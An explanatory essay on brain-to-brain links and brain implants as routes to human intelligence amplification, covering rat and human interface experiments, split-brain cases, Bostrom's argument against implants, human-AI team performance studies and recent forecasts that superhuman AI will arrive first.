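A computer that thinks along with a brain would need software to turn neural activity into something useful and send it back. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt) calls this the fundamental problem with such interfaces, because nobody knows how to write that software. Linking brains to each other might avoid the problem. Neurons already adjust to the signals that reach them, so engineers could connect two pieces of brain tissue and let the neurons learn to use the connection. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* suggests that a link might also carry knowledge people can't put into words, such as exactly how a surgeon moves their fingers in a difficult procedure.

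A recent experiment gives some support to the idea that neurons can organize a link themselves. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) describes work by Yoshiho Ikeuchi's team at the University of Tokyo on organoids, tiny clumps of human neural tissue grown from stem cells. The team put one, two or three organoids on a chip covered in electrodes and waited more than two weeks for them to grow fibers toward one another. Every day for the next two weeks, they stimulated two sites 100 times each. In the networks of three, the two sites were on different organoids, and the team recorded from the third.

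At first, a program that analyzed the recordings correctly identified which site the team had stimulated about half the time, no better than guessing. The two signals became easier to tell apart in the networks of three organoids, but not in the single organoids or the pairs.

No one had programmed the third organoid to separate the signals. But the organoids had grown real synapses with one another, and they had no existing knowledge for the new signals to disrupt. Benson-Tilsen points out that synapses often carry some signals back from the receiving neuron to the sending one. Electrodes would not reproduce this feedback, which may matter for learning.

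### Two hemispheres and two sisters

A bundle of fibers called the corpus callosum connects the brain's two hemispheres. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues studied people whose surgeons had cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. When the researchers flashed the word "spoon" on the left side of a screen, only the right hemisphere received it. The patient would typically report seeing nothing, because speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere. Yet the patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out a spoon by touch.

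Some philosophers and scientists conclude that cutting the main connection between the brain's hemispheres turns one mind into two, which would suggest that a good enough link between brains could turn two minds into one. Others disagree. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who had had this surgery. The patients couldn't compare objects on opposite sides of a screen, but they could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere on it. The researchers argued that the surgery had split the patients' perception but not their consciousness.

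A partial link may be enough to keep the hemispheres working together. In 2025, Santander and colleagues scanned six patients after this surgery. One still had about a centimeter of the bundle, and activity in that patient's two hemispheres remained coordinated almost normally. But that centimeter probably contains tens of millions of fibers.

Cutting the corpus callosum affects intelligence less than its size might suggest. Patients' scores on ordinary IQ tests usually change little after the operation. In 1989, Luck and colleagues found that split-brain patients could search a display about twice as fast when the items were divided between the two sides, apparently because each hemisphere searched its own half. Healthy people got no such benefit. But people born without a corpus callosum often struggle with unfamiliar, complex problems even when their IQ is normal, so the connection seems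 to help with some kinds of difficult thinking.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 who are joined at the head, are the closest natural case of two people with linked brains. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, structures that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Susan Dominus described them in The New York Times Magazine in 2011. Their family reported that each could sometimes sense what the other was touching, tasting or seeing. In one test, doctors covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light in her sister's, and electrodes picked up a response over the first girl's visual cortex.

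Most of this evidence comes from relatives, journalists and documentaries, and nobody has published a thorough set of controlled experiments. The twins have distinct personalities and tastes. One liked ketchup, and the other reportedly objected when her sister ate it. If the accounts are right, two people can share sensations and remain separate people. However, the twins' brains developed together from before birth, unlike those of two adults linked by implants.

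### Sending a choice from rat to rat

The first experiment to send information directly from one animal's brain to another's in real time was done at Duke University and reported in *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information* (Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues, 2013). The researchers put two rats in separate boxes, each with two levers. A light told the first rat which lever to press. A program counted spikes in that rat's motor cortex, compared the count with an average from earlier trials, and converted the difference into pulses of current in the second rat's motor cortex. Many pulses meant the right lever, and few meant the left.

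The second rat chose the correct lever 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers disconnected the cable. In another version, the first rat used its whiskers to feel whether a gap was wide or narrow, and the second rat chose correctly 62 percent of the time. The result was the same when the first rat was in Brazil and the second in North Carolina.

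For two equally likely options, the information in each choice is:

bits per choice = 1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

Here p is the proportion correct. A p of 0.64 gives about 0.06 bits. The first rat took an average of 20 seconds to press its lever, so the link carried roughly 0.003 bits per second, thousands of times less than conversation.

The researchers had already taught the second rat that a long train of pulses meant one lever and a single pulse meant the other, so the experiment didn't test whether neurons can learn to interpret the signals on their own. Even with perfect signals, the rat chose the correct lever only 79 percent of the time.

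The first rat received extra water whenever the second chose correctly, and the first rat's neural signal became slightly clearer after the second made a mistake. Pais-Vieira and colleagues saw this as a sign that the pair had become a single complex system. A simpler explanation is that the first rat was thirsty and tried harder after missing a reward.

Another experiment came closer to transferring something learned. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes how Deadwyler and colleagues recorded hippocampal activity in rats trained on a short-term memory task and delivered it to untrained rats, which then performed better. This suggests that one rat's hippocampal patterns can be of some use to another. But stimulation can also improve memory without carrying any content, and the experiment gives little evidence about whether knowledge more complex than that needed for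 a simple laboratory task could be transferred.

### Networks of rat brains

Two years later, the Duke group connected three or four rats into what it called a Brainet. *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues, 2015) compared these networks with single rats and with sessions in which the rats received no stimulation.

| Task | Network correct | Single rats correct | Without stimulation |
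|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two patterns of stimulation apart | 74% | 61% | 54% |
| Pass a pattern through three rats and back to the first | 35% | 16% | 8% |
| Identify two patterns, then a third that depends on both | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| "Forecast" changes in the chance of rain | 41% | not reported | 17% |

In the first task, all four rats received the same pattern at the same moment, and a computer combined the signals from their neurons, giving more weight to the most informative ones. The rats sent nothing to one another. Averaging alone should produce some improvement. If each rat provides an independent, equally noisy reading, averaging four of them doubles the signal relative to the noise. This would raise 61 percent to about 72 percent, close to the actual result.

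In the weather forecasting experiment, the computer did the reasoning. One rat received a pattern that stood for rising or falling temperature, and two others received one for air pressure, but the rats did not know that the patterns had anything to do with weather. The computer decoded their neural activity and applied a rule that the researchers had written, under which rain became more likely if the temperature rose and the pressure fell. It then sent the answer to all three rats as another pattern and decoded their response as the forecast.

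### Linking people

The best-known experiment with more than two people is *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018), in which groups of three played a game like Tetris. Two senders could see the whole screen and decided whether the falling block needed to rotate. The receiver had to make the move but couldn't see the gap at the bottom.

A sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second to send "rotate," or one flashing 15 times a second to send "don't rotate." Electrodes on the scalp detected which rhythm was stronger in the sender's brain activity. A magnetic coil over the receiver's visual cortex then made the receiver see a flash of light for "rotate" but not for "don't rotate." The receiver answered using the same kind of flashing lights, and the senders saw the result and could give advice a second time.

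Five groups played 16 rounds each and got an average of 81 percent right. The software reversed one sender's advice in ten of the 16 rounds, and receivers gradually learned from the flashes alone to follow the other sender. This is impressive for such a crude link, but people also learn whom to trust in ordinary conversation. Each message carried at most one bit, and senders would have finished sooner by speaking.

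*BrainNet* suggested stimulating other brain areas to deliver concepts, but progress has been slow. Andrea Stocco, one of its authors, told Waltz of IEEE Spectrum that perhaps four or five groups worldwide worked on brain-to-brain links, producing about one paper a year. *Direct Communication Between Brains*, a 2021 review, found that even the more complex applications sent only binary information.

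Recent experiments use better hardware but don't connect two people's thoughts. In *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces*, Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025) decoded eight commands from one person's brain signals and used them to steer two mice by stimulating their motor cortex. Each command could carry up to three bits, but information travelled only from the person to the mice.

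*Cortically Interfaced Human Avatar Enables Remote Volitional Grasp and Shared Discriminative Touch*, also from 2025, describes a two-way link between people. The participant with the implant, Keith Thomas, had been paralyzed from the chest down in a diving accident (Marsa, 2026). When Thomas tried to move his hand, a decoder stimulated another person's arm muscles, closing that person's hand around an object. Stimulation of Thomas's touch cortex then conveyed how firm the object was. Blindfolded, he identified the object correctly 64 percent of the time. He also helped a woman with an impaired arm pour from a bottle, succeeding 94 percent of the time. This could be valuable in rehabilitation, but no signal went into the second person's brain. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* notes that Neuralink's "Telepathy" implant doesn't exchange thoughts either, despite its name.

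### How many connections would it take?

Benson-Tilsen's most developed idea is to add connections within a single brain. *Prosthetic connectivity* proposes placing electrodes in several areas and joining them by wire or radio, so that a spike in one area stimulates neurons in another. More than half of the cerebrum is white matter, the long, thick fibers that connect distant areas, so evolution may have run out of room for useful connections. If wires take up less space than these fibers, which Benson-Tilsen assumes without a measurement, the skull would no longer limit how well connected a brain could be.

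Such links might also join brain areas that have little connection now. For example, signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and reasoning, could go to the visual cortex, so that a person might learn to see patterns in their own thinking. Tens of thousands of new connections might make a difference there because they would have few or no existing ones to compete with.

Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the brain may already have all the long-range connections it can use, or that people may be limited by how they think rather than by their wiring. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates that a major improvement in problem-solving would probably take more than a million connections, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the implants of the time. Both the million and the benefit are guesses. A million is only half a percent of the number of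 fibers in the corpus callosum, but implanting that many of today's electrodes would do a lot of damage.

Linking two people might take only about 10,000 connections. Neuralink plans to reach that many channels in 2027, but a link would need channels that write to the brain as well as read from it. tsvibt expects such a link to be faster than speech and to save people the effort of putting thoughts into words, but doubts it would make them much better at solving philosophical problems.

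Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola proposed a more gradual approach in "Coalescing Minds" (2012). Two people would each get an external cortex, which would slowly take over some of their thinking. Engineers could then connect the two external cortices. This would at least help the two people communicate better, and at most make them one mind, which Sotala and Valpola compare to a split-brain operation in reverse. Memories might also pass between people who otherwise stayed separate.

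Their proposal depends on the cortex using much the same learning method everywhere, so that an artificial piece could fit in. There is some evidence for this. In 2000, von Melchner and colleagues reported that after surgery rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, the ferrets could see with it, though less sharply. But the surgery took place soon after birth, when the brain is unusually adaptable. Each person would still need a very large number of connections to their own external cortex. A machine that could learn whatever the cortex learns would also already be close to human-level AI.

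### Smarter, or just better connected?

A linked group would be more intelligent in a meaningful sense if it could solve problems that the same people couldn't solve in the same time by talking and sharing a screen. None of these experiments made that comparison. BrainNet had no control group that was allowed to speak, and the Duke team compared its networks with single rats.

Research on ordinary pairs suggests that talking is hard to beat for simple judgments. In 2010, Bahrami and colleagues had two people decide which of two displays contained a slightly brighter pattern, and discuss their answers when they disagreed. Let s₁ and s₂ be how sensitive each person is to small differences. The pairs performed about as well as they should if they told each other how confident they were:

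talking: s = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

If they could somehow combine the raw signals in their brains, the best possible result would be:

perfect link: s = √(s₁² + s₂²)

For two observers who each have a sensitivity of 1, the formulas give a joint sensitivity of 1.41 whether they talk or use a perfect link. If the second person's sensitivity is only 0.4, talking gives 0.99, slightly worse than the better person alone, while a perfect link gives 1.08. A sensible team without a link would ignore the weaker observer and score 1. If a team does this whenever talking would lower its score, the formulas imply that a perfect link never beats it by more than about 8 percent.

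Harder problems leave more room for improvement, because people often fail to mention what only they know. In 1985, Stasser and Titus asked groups of students to choose among candidates for student president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but fewer than a quarter did when each member had only some of it, because members mostly discussed facts they all already knew. A link between their brains might bring out the facts that went unmentioned, but so might a chairperson who asks each member to write down everything they know.

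How much a link could help also depends on what makes groups intelligent. Woolley and colleagues reported in 2010 that a group's performance across many tasks depended only weakly on its members' intelligence, and more on whether they took turns speaking and read one another's emotions well. If so, better communication could help a lot. But in 2017, Bates and Gupta found that individual IQ explained most of the differences between groups, which would make a link less useful unless it also improved each person's reasoning.

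A very close link could even make a group worse by spreading errors. Suppose that n people each make an estimate, and that their errors have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If people's errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is zero, and averaging 100 people's estimates reduces the variance to a hundredth of one person's. If ρ is 0.5, averaging any number of estimates can't reduce the variance below half of one person's, a level that two people with independent errors would reach. Members of a well-organized team can form their own opinions before they compare them, but this might be difficult for people whose brains constantly influenced one another.

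The best case for a larger mind involves ideas that require one person to combine knowledge held by different people. For example, a biologist may have noticed an odd pattern, while a mathematician knows a theorem that would explain it. In conversation, the biologist has to realize that the pattern is worth mentioning and then describe it well enough for the mathematician to think of the theorem. With a deep enough link, the pattern might remind the mathematician of the theorem directly. But the mathematician might have to learn some biology before the pattern meant anything to them.

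## Could an interface make a person superhumanly intelligent?

An interface could make a person part of a system more intelligent than any human, but the machine might supply nearly all of that intelligence. Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that an implant would give a healthy person little that a screen couldn't provide more safely, and most of his argument has held up well. Later experiments have also found that when AI is better than people at a task, people who work with it tend to do worse than the AI would alone.

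### Bostrom's five steps

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the hope that an implant would give human thought a computer's perfect memory, fast arithmetic and rapid data transfer. The argument against it goes roughly as follows:

1. Brain surgery is risky, so a healthy person would need a very large benefit to accept it.
2. Improving a healthy brain is much harder than treating a damaged one.
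3. Healthy people can get most of the benefits by using computers through their eyes, ears and hands.
4. Sending more data into the brain would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the parts that make sense of the data improved too.
5. Those parts include almost the whole brain, so the upgrade would amount to building human-level AI. Such an AI would not need a skull, because "a computer might as well have a metal casing as one of bone."

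As evidence of risk, Bostrom cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than comparable patients on verbal fluency, selective attention, color naming and verbal memory. But those implants stimulate structures deep in the brain, while most newer interfaces record from its outer layer and have an encouraging safety record so far. Some companies also hope to avoid pushing electrodes into the brain at all. Max Hodak of Science Corporation told TIME about a different idea, a chip with 100,000 electrodes that would grow into the brain and form a billion synapses. It would still carry only 100,000 separate signals.

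The first premise is therefore weaker than it was in 2014. But safer surgery only reduces the risk of getting an implant, and the later premises are about how much a healthy person would benefit from one.

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) explains why treatment should be easier than enhancement. Someone may be able to repair a well-designed system by finding and fixing the broken part, but improving one that already works well requires understanding much more about how it works. Even treatment is hard and has taken BCI companies a long time. In June 2025, *Brain-computer interfaces* (Works in Progress) reported that no interface had approval for use outside clinical trials, although China has since approved one.

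The results of 2025 and 2026 barely test this second premise, because the main implant trials enroll patients. One Neuralink participant now scores slightly higher than the average mouse user at selecting targets, which is technically an enhancement, but far from one of intelligence.

### What a screen can't do

The third premise has grown stronger. A researcher interviewed by the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that someone who wants to win at chess can ask a computer for good moves without building it into their head. The same is now true of most questions a person might ask an AI model. tsvibt describes a class of proposed implants as "really expensive augmented reality." An implant could show its user a compass or an infrared view with their eyes closed, but special glasses would do nearly as well without brain surgery.

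Bostrom's argument relies heavily on how much information the eye takes in. People send out far less, so perhaps an implant should help with output instead. Hodak told TIME that getting information into the brain is already easy, but getting it out is limited.

An experiment on persuasion suggests that slow output holds people back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, at changing people's minds about British policies in text chats. The AI models shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write replies of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending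 each one, to match the debaters' usual pace.

A faster connection might therefore help a debater, but it probably wouldn't close the gap. The debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds, or 34 words per minute, and most people can type faster than that. They presumably spent much of their time reading, remembering facts and deciding what to say. The unrestricted AI averaged 294 words per reply and began almost at once. A person talking at a normal pace would need 110 seconds to say that many words, even without pausing to think.

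A tighter feedback loop could help more than extra speed. tsvibt imagines someone adjusting many settings of a computation by thought while watching a probability distribution or a vector field change on a screen. If each adjustment took almost no effort, the person might explore ideas that would otherwise take too much work.

The value of an implant that sends a person's thoughts to a computer depends on what the computer can work out for itself. A chess player would have little to gain from sending an engine each move that came to mind, because an engine that can see the board can evaluate every legal move anyway. A mathematician with a half-formed idea would have more to gain, because the computer can't easily guess the idea. Communicating such ideas is a plausible but still speculative use for an output implant in a healthy person.

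### More input, better input or a new brain

Measurements of human bit rates support Bostrom's fourth premise, since they place the bottleneck in the brain rather than the eyes. But a different kind of input might help even if more input wouldn't. On a screen, thousands of changing numbers would look like static, and a viewer would have to keep searching for the ones that mattered. An implant could deliver each number to the same neurons every time, so the brain might learn to notice a change without searching. Benson-Tilsen suggests using this method to feed in the internal activity of a capable neural network, or images with more than the three color values the eye can distinguish at each point. Another suggestion is to deliver a whole paragraph at once, since the eye sees only a few words sharply at a time. Benson-Tilsen doubts this would achieve much, because the result might feel like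 having memorized the paragraph, and the person would still have to go through it to use it.

The fifth premise has a gap, because there are many possible upgrades between leaving the brain alone and replacing nearly all of it. For example, people can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, and a device that doubled that number might improve their reasoning without reproducing the rest of the brain. A hybrid of brain and machine could also outperform either one alone as long as each did something the other couldn't. Some defenders of this route accept that the machine's share would keep growing until the biological part hardly mattered, but argue that the hybrid could reach superintelligence before then.

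Progress in AI has strengthened Bostrom's conclusion despite this gap. Developers have built machines that can reason about a wide range of subjects without being connected to anyone's brain. A component good enough to improve a person's reasoning can usually run on an ordinary computer too. The case for a hybrid therefore depends on finding something useful that a computer can do only while connected to a brain.

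### What should the computer compute?

Benson-Tilsen's main objection is that even if surgery were perfectly safe and the connection had unlimited capacity, a programmer would not know what to send back to the brain to make the person think better. The designers of a cochlear implant know what they are trying to convey because they can record the sound, but nobody has a similar description of the neural activity that would help someone find a new proof.

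tsvibt considers several possibilities:

- **Prediction.** A large neural network would learn to forecast the activity of certain neurons between a tenth of a second and five seconds ahead, and the implant would feed its forecasts back into the brain. This might work like a more powerful cerebellum, the region that helps to coordinate movement.
- **Many functions at once.** The computer would run the brain's signals through a wide variety of complicated functions, and the brain would learn which of the results were useful.
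- **Saving a thought.** The implant would record activity in many places during a train of thought and play it back later, so that the person could pick up where they had left off.

None of these is obviously a route to much greater intelligence. A network that predicts a person's neural activity predicts what the brain was about to do anyway, so it might just deliver the same idea slightly sooner. The second design would help only if one of its functions happened to be useful. A saved thought might lose its meaning as the brain's code drifted, and an implant that sampled a few thousand neurons might miss most of the thought.

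The objection doesn't apply to every kind of help. Programmers know how to write software that does arithmetic, searches documents or simulates a bridge, and all of this makes people more capable. But these programs work on words, numbers and pictures that the user understands, and a screen can deliver those.

Programmers might also get around the problem by letting a learning algorithm discover which signals help. This works well for decoders, because a person using one can show many times a minute whether it got the right word or target. An algorithm meant to improve someone's mathematical insight would get much less feedback, since it can take months to find out whether an idea is any good. The programmers could train it on quick puzzles instead, but the person might then get better at those puzzles without gaining mathematical insight.

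Benson-Tilsen also sets a very high standard in an overview of intelligence amplification, where the goal is to create many people seven standard deviations above average, a level about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. An interface could fall far short of that and still make a scientist noticeably more productive.

### Algernon's law

Even a signal that made people smarter might have a hidden drawback. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, proposed that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon" whose intelligence rises after surgery and then collapses.

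If a simple mutation could have made people much smarter without a drawback, it would probably have appeared and spread long ago, so any simple improvement still available is likely to have one. One possible drawback, described by Yudkowsky, is that if constant stimulation makes one ability take over more neurons, other abilities may be left with fewer. A device that strengthened every memory might also make the important ones harder to find.

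Yudkowsky calls the law a tool rather than a physical limit. Bostrom and Sandberg turn it into a question for anyone proposing an enhancement: if the change is such an improvement, why haven't people already evolved it? They describe three kinds of good answer.

Conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy. A brain that used more energy could have been fatal when food was scarce, but many people today would gladly eat more in exchange for more mental energy. Babies' heads also had to fit through the birth canal, but surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section.

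Evolution favored traits that led to more descendants, which is not what most people care about most. For example, boredom may have kept human ancestors from wasting effort, but a scientist might be glad to feel less of it.

The last is that engineers have materials that evolution never had. tsvibt lists metal, wires, radios and practically unlimited electric power.

An external computer clearly falls under this last exception, since no mutation could have connected our ancestors' brains to one. Algernon's law is therefore a weak objection to an external cortex. It is a stronger objection to devices that only turn existing circuits up or down, such as one that stimulates the hippocampus to strengthen memory. Benson-Tilsen puts more hope in choosing or editing the genes of future children, partly because billions of people already carry different combinations of the relevant genes, so researchers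 can see which ones are associated with higher intelligence.

### When the human part sets the pace

Suppose that engineers solve all of these problems, and a person can hand any part of a task to a machine that finishes it instantly. If the machine takes over a fraction f of the work, the person still has to do the rest, so the greatest possible speedup is:

speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. The table applies it to a project that would take a person 100 hours alone.

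| Share of the work moved to the machine | Human time left | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 hours | 2 times |
| 85% | 15 hours | 6.7 times |
| 90% | 10 hours | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 hour | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 6 minutes | 1,000 times |

If the machine is s times faster than the person instead of instant, the speedup is 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s). A machine that does 90 percent of the work ten times faster than the person would speed up the project only about fivefold.

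The 85 percent row matches Licklider's estimate of the clerical share of his "thinking" time. Handing over all of it would make someone like Licklider about seven times faster. To become a hundred times faster, they would also have to hand over 14 of the 15 hours left in every 100, which is most of what Licklider counted as real thinking.

A better interface can save only the time a person spends communicating with the machine. Suppose a task takes 100 hours, and a machine can do 90 hours of the work in almost no time. The person spends two of the remaining ten hours typing instructions and waiting for text to reach their brain. A perfect implant would eliminate those two hours but not the other eight, which the person spends thinking, so it would raise the speedup from 10 to 12.5.

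The formula assumes that the project stays the same, but people who can get work done easily often take on something bigger. A biologist might test a hundred hypotheses instead of one, and could make a discovery they would never have made alone. Somebody still has to choose the hypotheses and judge the results, though, and if the biologist does, that work will grow with the project.

If the machine could also do the last 1 percent, keeping a person involved would make the whole project far slower. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the person improves the result.

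### Chess with a machine partner

Chess players have been testing whether computers can augment human thinking for longer than almost anyone. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess," in which each player could consult a chess program. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in this format, a month after beating him 4–0 in fast games without computers. Kasparov said the programs had canceled out his advantage in calculation.

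For a while, people and chess programs played better together than either did alone. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that these teams, known as centaurs, beat the best humans and the best machines in tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. The players said they could recognize positions in which their own judgment was better than their programs', even though the programs were already superhuman overall.

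*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes evidence that as engines improved, ordinary chess skill came to matter less in these teams, while skill at choosing and tuning the engines mattered more. It also explains why overruling a much stronger engine is more likely to hurt than help. If the engine finds the best move 99 times out of 100, a player can improve on its choice in only one of those cases and risks picking a worse move in the rest.

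Players in correspondence chess have days to think about each move, and the official rules let them use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how a human could still win such games until recently. In 2017, Jon Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that at first seemed to lose a piece. A human had thought of the move, and a computer had confirmed it. By the 32nd world championship, which began in 2020, winning had become much harder. In one game of that final, Edwards maneuvered for 37 moves to make an opponent advance a single pawn, but only drew. He won the title with only two wins, one of which resulted from a clerical error.

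The next final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025, and 126 of its 136 games were draws. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes all ten wins to the sudden death of one player. The ten opponents who won against him drew all their other games and shared the title.

In nearly three years, none of these experts beat another expert who was using a similar engine. This doesn't prove that they contributed nothing, because two perfect players might always draw, and nobody entered an engine on its own for comparison.

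Shoresh argues that people could still help in principle. The study paired a program that imitates human players with a much stronger engine, and found that a team could do better than either alone if it knew which to trust in each position. However, a third program learned to make that choice without any knowledge of chess and outdid the expert in the study, so a machine might also be the one managing a good team.

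### Does a person still help?

Outside chess, the most useful evidence comes from experiments that test people alone, AI alone and both together. Let P(H), P(A) and P(H + A) be their scores. There are then two ways to judge the team:

gain over the person = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Synergy is the harder test, because the team has to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from an earlier study, in which people got advice from AI systems that were right 73 percent of the time.

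| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |

A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore bad advice. The participants knew enough about birds to catch many of the AI's mistakes. They were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they were often wrong when they overruled the AI.

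The same pattern appeared across 370 results from 106 experiments. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations so they could combine tests with different scoring. On average, teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Teams beat people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

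Those experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 results. But only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The gap looks wider than before, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

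Better teamwork might recover some of the loss. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the earlier experiments and found tentative evidence of higher synergy where people learned whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when people got that feedback and worse teamwork when they didn't.

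Where people still help a strong AI, they often have something it lacks. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), an AI model and a person each controlled a figure in a maze, and one of them had to reach a target in as few turns as possible. In some cases the person had an advantage, which was a shorter route to the target rather than greater intelligence. The models that were good at mazes involved the person in about 80 percent of first decisions in those cases, but almost always moved for themselves when the person had no such advantage.

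Knowledge about a case can give people a similar advantage. According to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), the older model GPT-4o scored 57 alone and 92 with context from experts. Clinicians' input could also lead models to give harmful advice. GPT-5 scored above 80 without that help on its higher settings. A doctor can type the missing facts, so this kind of contribution doesn't require a brain implant.

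In forecasting, the person may matter more than the AI model. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports that the accuracy of people working with AI depended on what they brought to the task, not on how well their model scored on benchmarks. But the study had only 78 participants, and those working with AI were split among four models, so it could easily have missed a difference between the models.

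All of these studies use fairly short tasks with clear scores. They provide little evidence about a scientist who spends years choosing which problems to work on, which may be where a person adds most. Even the 2024 analysis found a small average synergy of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

### A superhuman system or a superhuman person?

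A beginner who plays the moves suggested by a chess engine can beat the world champion. The beginner and the engine together are a superhuman chess player, but the beginner's own skill hasn't changed. The same would be true if an implant delivered the moves silently, or even made the beginner's hand reach for the right piece.

Medicine provides a less extreme case. In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), 81 orthopedic physicians worked on cases with and without an AI system called OrthoPilot. Working alone, OrthoPilot outscored the unaided doctors. With its help, doctors at all three levels of experience scored between 72.7 and 76.0 percent, and residents did better than unaided experts. This is good for patients, but if years of training make so little difference to the result, much of the expertise is probably coming from OrthoPilot.

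A person can also learn something from a superhuman machine and keep it. In 2025, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and selected ones that didn't appear in human games but looked teachable. They showed examples to four elite grandmasters, who then did better at finding the moves with no implant or machine to help them. This made them slightly better chess players, though still far weaker than AlphaZero.

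A fair test of an external cortex would leave it connected, since nobody expects a person to think well after losing part of their brain. The test could give the same difficult problems to the AI alone, to people using it through a screen, and to people connected to it by an implant. Comparing the two groups of people would show whether the implant added anything over the screen, and comparing both groups with the AI alone would show whether the people added anything. An implant could be said to make a person superhumanly intelligent only if its users outperformed both the screen users and the AI alone across nearly every kind of intellectual work.

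## Could augmentation arrive before superhuman AI, or keep pace with it?

Superhuman AI will very probably arrive first. Some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, two years before Neuralink hopes to have approval to sell its first implant to patients. Other forecasters think superhuman AI is decades away, but no company has a schedule for a device that makes healthy people much smarter, because nobody knows how to design one.

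### How close is superhuman AI?

AI models can already do hours of skilled work without help. METR, a group that tests AI systems, times human experts on software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. The record was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The AI experts in the institute's survey that spring had expected the record to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, so most of the progress they expected in eight months happened in less than three weeks. Models have also beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds in text chats.

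AI is now speeding up its own development too. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026), converts this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 at less than 4 percent.

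All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. These forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

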